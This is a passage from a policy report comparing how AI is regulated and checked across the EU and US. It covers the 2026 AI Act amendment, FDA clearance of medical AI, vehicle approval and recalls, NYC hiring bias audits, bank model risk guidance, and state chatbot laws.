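There may not be enough qualified assessors at first, so the amendment lets notified bodies that already work under a product law assess AI too, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The designation uses codes for types of technology as well as types of product, including separate codes for image processing and generative AI, so a body that checks scanners won't automatically be able to assess a triage assistant built on a language model.

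### Registration, monitoring and reassessment

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must register itself and the system in the EU database. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The Act has no such registration duty for systems that are high-risk only through Annex I.

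The provider must then collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers hold much of the relevant information, so a good plan for the triage assistant has to arrange for hospitals to share patient outcomes. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template.

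Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office for certain systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permitted dates, counted from when it learns of the incident, are:

- 15 days in general;
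- 10 days if somebody has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the CV-screening tool rejected qualified women because of their sex, its provider might have to report the incident, even though nobody was physically hurt. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of such breaches, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

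The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen wouldn't count, but replacing the triage assistant's language model with a newer one could easily count, because the accuracy figures in the documentation came from the old model. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't trigger a new assessment.

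### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for Annex I systems by 12 months. It did not change the schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models.

Many existing products will be exempt for longer than that. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the high-risk requirements start to apply to it, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be sold to private employers in 2035 with no conformity assessment. Software companies update their products often, though, so an update will probably change the design significantly sooner or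 later. Still, the rule gives companies some reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning a product, even where a redesign would make it safer.

Systems for public authorities lose this protection on August 2, 2030. That date, which was also in the original 2024 Act, appears in Article 111(2), the paragraph on systems already on the market. The regulation therefore doesn't support Cooley's description of it as a special extended deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use. A new recruitment tool that a company first sells to a city government in 2028 must comply from the start, while one that the city bought in 2026 has until August 2030.

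The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, so AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims doesn't count. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, which probably limits the effect of the change. For example, software that decides which of four lifts to send, in order to shorten waiting times, would normally be outside the definition unless a fault could move a lift with its doors open. In addition, a product no longer meets the condition of outside assessment if it needs that assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

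Further exemptions may follow. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where the product laws in Section A already give at least as much protection as the AI Act, so that the Act's matching duties can be limited.

Legislators moved the whole machinery sector from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so makers of AI-enabled machines will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council justified this by citing the risk of overlap between the two laws. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. These must apply by August 2, 2028, the same day as the rules for other Annex I products.

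Trade unions objected that the move weakens protection for people who work with these machines. Their worry is reasonable, even though the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Workers lose requirements that legislators have already adopted, in exchange for ones that the Commission has to write. The regulation also describes the additions as "health and safety requirements", whereas the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well. Annex III partly closes that gap because it still covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers, including when the data come from a machine.

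### Did the missing standards justify a delay?

Articles 9 to 15 use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" and leave the details to harmonised standards. A standard could specify, for example, how to test a ranking system for bias and what to record. Providers don't have to follow a standard, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without standards, each provider has to interpret the requirements itself and defend its interpretation if an authority disagrees.

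The European standards organisations missed their deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the planned standards. The regulation gives this as a main reason for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. A small company would have had to pay for tests and documentation in 2026, and might have had to pay again if a later standard required something different. The problem was worse for biometric products, because without standards a notified body must assess them, and member states were late in setting up the system that authorises those bodies.

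*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a delay leaves those demands in place. The description of the changes as cosmetic is largely correct for Annex III, since the CV-screening tool will have to meet almost the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. It is less true of Annex I, where the machinery change and the narrower definition of a safety component alter which products the Act covers.

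One can also object that people scored by these systems must wait 16 months longer for protection because other organisations worked slowly. The Act lets the Commission respond to late standards by adopting "common specifications", which give providers the same presumption of conformity. But writing them would also have taken time, and much of the expertise that the standards bodies were already using. By mid-2026, some delay was therefore probably hard to avoid, though not necessarily one of 16 months.

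The extra time will help only if the remaining standards arrive soon enough. Companies need months to adapt their products and documentation to a new standard, so one published in November 2027 would help few of them. The new dates apply even if the standards aren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment also requires the Commission to request joint standards covering both the AI Act and the product laws. These could save manufacturers duplicate work later, but they give the standards organisations more to write before 2028.

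## How do regulators check AI in medical devices and vehicles?

Medical devices and cars came under safety laws long before the AI Act, and regulators have mostly fitted AI into their existing procedures. As a result, a company in the United States usually needs federal permission to sell software that detects strokes, but not to deploy software that drives a car on public roads.

### When does software become a medical device?

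US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

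- it does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or diagnostic tests;
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

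Software that passes can go on sale without any FDA review. Software that advises patients directly never qualifies.

The FDA rewrote this guidance on January 6, 2026, and corrected it on January 29. The agency did not ask for public comments first, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). A program that gives only one recommendation still formally fails the third condition. But if only one option makes clinical sense and the program otherwise qualifies, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

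Software that would otherwise be exempt can count as a device if its predictions are urgent. The FDA would not oversee a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee. The FDA cites automation bias, which gets worse when staff have no time to consider other information.

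The triage assistant would probably meet the first two conditions, because it reads a nurse's notes and routine vital signs. It fails the fourth because a nurse in a busy emergency department can't stop to examine the reasoning behind each score. Two of the FDA's examples of devices resemble the assistant: software that alerts staff to possible sepsis or stroke, and software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist hospital. The assistant would still be a device if its manual said that the nurse has the final say. The company could sell the same language model for compiling discharge papers without FDA review, even if some nurses then used it to decide whom to see first.

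### Three routes to the American market

The maker of a device that needs FDA review has three main routes. In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (the predicate). If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category of device and sets conditions for it. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show, without relying on a predicate, that the device is safe and effective.

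Nearly all AI devices take the first route, 510(k). It accounted for 1,195 of the 1,247 devices (96%) on the FDA's list of AI devices in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The route dates from 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad powers over devices and thousands of products were already in use. Comparing a new product with an existing one works well for a scalpel but is less informative for AI, because two programs can have the same purpose and be trained on data from very different patients. The FDA can ask for performance tests, and often does, but the legal test is still whether the new device is equivalent to the old one.

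The triage assistant might need the De Novo route if no similar text-based tool is on the market. Makers of competing tools could then use it as their predicate.

### The EU's risk classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Its Rule 11 classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment according to the harm a wrong decision could cause.

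| Possible harm from a wrong decision | Class | Who reviews before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III | Notified body |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb | Notified body |
| Less serious harm | IIa | Notified body |

Some other medical software falls into class I, which the maker assesses alone. The triage assistant is probably in class IIb, because under EU guidance the class depends partly on the software's role, and triage counts as guiding care rather than making the diagnosis. Taken literally, Rule 11 could put the assistant in class III, since a patient who waits too long may die.

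For class III devices, the notified body examines every technical file, including the maker's evaluation of the clinical evidence. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, it examines the files for a sample of the company's range. It returns at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The German hospitals therefore rely on regular reviews by a private body, while the Illinois hospitals rely on clearance from a government agency, the FDA, that has no expiry date.

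### Updates agreed in advance

A device maker in the US normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves by retraining, this could mean a new submission for every worthwhile update. Since 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

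FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The device's intended use must stay the same.

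Suppose the FDA has authorised the triage assistant with a plan to retrain it on new hospital cases. The retraining is meant to reduce false alarms, in which the assistant ranks patients as urgent although they could safely wait. Under the plan, the company must show with 95% confidence that the share of truly urgent patients the retrained assistant catches is no more than 2 percentage points below that of the authorised version. Three emergency physicians judge the true urgency of each test case, and the cases come from hospitals that supplied no training data.

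After a year the company retrains the model, and false alarms fall from 30% to 24% of the patients who could wait. The test set also contains 4,000 truly urgent patients. The authorised version catches 3,680 of them (92%) and the new one 3,660 (91.5%). To find out whether this half-point drop could be hiding a larger one, the company looks at the patients on whom the two versions disagree. The new version misses 100 patients whom the old one caught, and catches 80 whom the old one missed. The standard error of the difference is roughly

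√(100 + 80) / 4,000 = 0.34 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a drop of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.2. Even a drop of about 1.2 points is within the limit, so the plan allows the update. The company records the results, updates the instructions, tells the hospitals and installs the new version without a new submission. If the test had included only 400 urgent patients, with the same rates, the interval would have extended to a drop of 2.6 points, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

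The new version missed 20 more urgent patients in the test. Whether fewer false alarms justify those misses is a medical judgement, and the FDA made it when it accepted the 2-point limit.

The company then notices that the retrained model can also predict which waiting patients will get worse within six hours, and it wants to advertise this. Although the software is the same version that just passed, this update falls outside the plan and needs a new submission, because the plan has no method for testing predictions and the claim would change how nurses use the product. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that, after retraining, can predict a crisis before it starts.

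An update can also fall outside the plan because of how the company tested it. If one physician had judged the test cases instead of three, the company would have broken its own protocol and would probably need a new submission, even for the reduction in false alarms. Selling a device after departing from the plan can make it legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

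The law is also meant to prevent slow drift through the 510(k) route. A competitor that uses the triage assistant as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a new submission. Still, the FDA does not normally review individual updates before they reach patients. It relies on the company to run its own tests honestly and keep records that an inspector could read later.

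### How much evidence stands behind authorised devices?

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update on September 4, 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorized each listed device through one of the three routes, but a hospital can't learn from the listing how the maker tested the device or on whom.

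*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or doctors get the tool. The study shows how little evidence a hospital can check when choosing between products. The FDA may have seen more, since some manufacturers may have given it data that never became public.

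*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

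This fits the idea that limited testing misses faults, but the study can't prove it, because the makers, not the researchers, decided which devices to test clinically. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed their products to market, as the researchers suspect, but they may also have more customers to notice faults. A recall can also be a routine software fix, so we can't assume that all 182 recalls involved injured patients.

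### Devices built on language models

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device based on a large language model. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that there were none as of September 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such clearances, describes it as a conversational front end on a fixed medical protocol, with clinicians supervising. A specific clearance number is better evidence than a general denial, and the two sources may also differ on whether a model that only handles the conversation counts. In July 2025 the FDA was still working out how to identify such devices, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*,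 so the list was little help then.

There are no special rules yet for medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The agency stressed that the paper changes no policy, and it left open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington (2026) points out that the paper also doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

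A language model accepts almost any input and can answer in too many ways to test them all, MedTech Dive explains. The FDA therefore suggests examining a device that uses one somewhat like a young doctor. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and cases. According to Innolitics, these would check whether the device can, for example, recognise an emergency, stay within its permitted task, and give the same answer when a question is reworded. A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would also fail.

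The second step would be "clinical confirmation", which tests the software on real patients' data or in realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a hospital but staff don't see its output. Other options include tests with actors playing patients and a full clinical study, though Hall Render (2026) notes that the FDA wouldn't expect a prospective trial of every device.

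The amount of evidence a maker needs would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how bad a wrong answer could be. The triage assistant would rank high on both, while a program that suggests a cream for poison ivy would rank low, even though it might run on the same model.

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale captures one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring only finds errors that somebody records, and the first patients bear the risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

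Device makers that build on someone else's model often can't tell the FDA how it was trained. The FDA suggests letting the model's developer file this information confidentially, for device makers to refer to. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would encourage developers to do it.

### Why a win on simulated cases is not a clearance

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in Science. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

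These differences are large enough to make it hard to argue that AI can't reason about diagnoses. An FDA reviewer would still have to ask what the product is, because a clearance covers a particular device with a stated use. Under the FDA's discussion paper, the maker would have to test the version that users get, "not the foundation model standing alone".

Simulated cases also leave out some of the work, because doctors have already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. In an emergency department, the patient may be confused, the nurse may mishear a drug name, and most people with chest pain don't have a rare disease. Lenz explains that the FDA is considering clinical confirmation as well because benchmarks may miss such problems with users, workflow and patient populations. A result like Microsoft's would be a strong reason to begin a shadow deployment of the triage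 assistant. The hospital could then compare the assistant's scores with its own patients' outcomes before any nurse acted on the scores.

### Vehicles: approval before sale or recall afterwards

European countries have long required an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under current EU rules, the manufacturer applies to a national authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, and a designated testing organisation carries out or witnesses the tests. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer can sell vehicles that match it throughout the EU. The authority also checks that the vehicles produced continue to match the approved type. The manufacturer needs further approval for any software update that affects the approved features.

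Track tests can cover only a small part of what an automated car will meet on the road. Since 2022, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles have therefore also required regulators to assess the manufacturer's safety management and its argument that the vehicle is safe, including evidence from simulations. Manufacturers must keep reporting how the vehicles perform in service.

Many of the technical requirements come from United Nations agreements, which let countries recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, first allowed cars to drive themselves in traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent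 body for a vote in June. UN regulations normally enter into force about half a year after a vote, so a text adopted in June would apply from early 2027 at the earliest.

The United States chose self-certification for vehicles in 1966. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later buy and test it. The standards cover features such as brakes and airbags. None sets a test for how well a vehicle drives itself, although some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA relies mainly on evidence from vehicles already on the road. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in 2025 it set a five-day deadline for reporting the most serious ones. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, though companies usually start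 one themselves.

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. Waymo had already sent out new software by mid-November. The repair was fast because no car had to go to a workshop and no authority had to approve the software first, but the district reported further violations after Waymo had told it about software changes.

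Under a European-style approval, examiners could have demanded evidence on school buses before the first taxi carried a passenger, while NHTSA had to wait until cars had driven past real ones. But the examiners would have caught this fault only if they had thought of a stopped school bus and tested enough variations of the scene.

The American system also depends on companies reporting accurately. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged them about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they respond after a collision. Its first crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

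## How is AI checked in hiring, lending and consumer chatbots?

When a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can't tell whether similar applicants did better. Such unfairness shows up mostly in statistics about many people, and the employer or lender holds the data. Harm from a chatbot may be visible only in a private conversation. Checks on these products therefore depend heavily on what companies must measure and whom they must tell.

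### New York City's bias audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotion, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The tool's vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring it is done.

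The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and reach $1,500 for later ones.

The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

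Suppose an employer uses the CV-screening tool to pass the best-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 140 of 1,000 women (14%). The ratio for women is 14/20 = 0.70, and for men it is 1.00 by definition. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city does not require tools to meet it. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant's legal case, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing one.

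### What a ratio of 0.70 leaves out

The ratio alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap. If men and women had the same chance of being selected, a gap of at least 6 percentage points between 1,000 men and 1,000 women would arise less than once in a thousand times. If the tool had selected 20 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

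It also matters which jobs people applied for. The 2,000 applications might have been for two jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Marketing | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 0.70 |

Here the tool selects women and men at the same rate for each job. The combined ratio is low only because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. A combined ratio near 1.00 can also hide a large gap in one job.

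For tools that give applicants a score, the city's rules use a different calculation. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio is 48/52 = 0.92. But this employer advances only the top 17% of applicants, and at that cutoff the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.70. Readers can therefore learn little from the published ratio about who gets an interview.

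Even a ratio of 1.00 wouldn't show that the tool picks good employees, because it could be choosing at random. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the inclusion of different groups among the problems they met. They work for the audit firm Eticas.ai and built software to automate these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the market as well as first-hand experience of it.

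### How many employers complied?

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, because the city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider can't easily check. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law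 applies to them as "unfettered". Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell from the absence of an audit whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

The city had the power to find out, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In that time, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about these tools. State auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's information line, and 75% didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

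In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 cases are only potential violations, for the same reason Wright and colleagues couldn't count violations. But the gap between one case and 17 at the same companies is hard to explain without poor checking. Waiting for complaints was also a weak method, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, especially if the employer hasn't sent the required notice.

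New York City committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

Illinois doesn't require a bias audit for hiring tools. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 may have a bigger legal problem than a New York City employer that only has to publish the ratio, but Illinois doesn't require anyone to calculate it. From December 2027, the EU will require hiring tools to be tested before sale.

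### How banks check their models

Banks used statistical models for credit decisions long before language models existed. Supervisors expect banks to practise model risk management, which means controlling the losses and bad decisions that a faulty or misused model can cause. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main bank regulators, set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7.

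Under that approach, the people who build a model document its purpose, data and limits. Staff who did not build it and don't depend on its results then validate it. They check whether the reasoning is sound, rerun tests, try alternatives and keep comparing its predictions with actual results. They need enough authority to delay or restrict a model that a profitable department wants to use. The bank's internal auditors check that this process works, and government examiners can read the records and question the staff.

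Suppose a credit model predicts that 4% of a group of 5,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people. After a year, 260 have defaulted. If defaults were independent of one another, chance would typically move the total by about 14 either way, so an excess of 60 is very unlikely to be luck. The validators might find that the model was trained on data from years when interest rates were low. The bank could then recalibrate the model, limit its use to smaller loans or replace it.

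This check is more demanding than New York City's bias audit in some ways, because the validators can see the model's design and follow its results over time. But they are the bank's employees or contractors, and the public never sees their report. They also mainly test how well the model predicts, and a model can predict defaults accurately and still turn down one ethnic group much more often than another. Fair-lending law deals with discrimination separately. It also requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and a low score from a computer doesn't count as one.

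### The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Under the new guidance, the amount of checking depends on how much a model matters to the bank (CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026).

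American Banker quotes the OCC as saying that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is an odd reason to leave them out of guidance on risk. Suppose a bank uses a traditional formula to score loan applicants and a language model to summarise their bank statements for the loan officer. The guidance covers only the formula, though an invented debt in the language model's summary could also lead the bank to refuse someone a mortgage.

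The bank still has to control that risk. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to generative AI, but banks have no agreed way to validate it. The old methods don't transfer easily, because a summary can't be compared with a single correct outcome and a developer may update the model without the bank's involvement. The regulators planned to ask the public for information on these questions, and CRA still described that request as planned in July 2026.

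State regulators oversee US insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half of the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, including testing and vendor oversight, and regulators can ask to see the records. Unlike the bank guidance, the bulletin covers generative AI.

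### European banks under two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. Banks and insurers already have extensive duties under financial law. To avoid a second set of inspectors, the national authority that supervises a bank will normally also enforce the Act's high-risk rules for the bank's credit systems. If the bank is in the EU's common supervision system, that authority must pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank, which oversees the largest banks directly.

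A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both the system's provider and its deployer. If the bank follows EU rules on how banks govern themselves, the Act treats it as having met most of the requirement for a quality management system. It must still manage risks, monitor the system after launch and report incidents as the Act requires. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions.

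The two sets of rules have different aims, though. Some EU banks use their own models, which a supervisor must first approve, to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The supervisor mainly checks whether the bank could survive a wave of defaults. A bank could hold plenty of capital and still refuse loans unfairly, so supervisors who are used to examining financial strength will have to learn to examine discrimination too.

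### Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to cover hiring, lending, insurance and other important decisions in one law. It would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to manage the risks of discrimination and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's likely effects. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act before it took effect.

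Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It requires notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, but no longer requires impact assessments.

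Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which were reflected in federal efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's delay. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

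The replacement leaves more of the checking to the person affected. An applicant rejected with help from the CV-screening tool will learn that software was involved and can ask for a person to review the decision. That review could correct a mistake in one application, but it is much less likely to uncover a ratio of 0.70, because neither the applicant nor the reviewer sees the other 1,999 applications. For the impact assessment, someone at the company would at least have had to look for a pattern across applications.

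Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026 and took comments until October 26. The proposal also covers the state's new chatbot law.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve require the company to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. According to the lawyer Eichen, these duties fall on the operator, the company or person offering the chatbot to the public, regardless of whose model it runs on.

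The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes some video-game characters and bots used only for customer service. It can include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even if it wasn't designed as a companion.

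If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is not one. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals and describes the protocols, without any personal information. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

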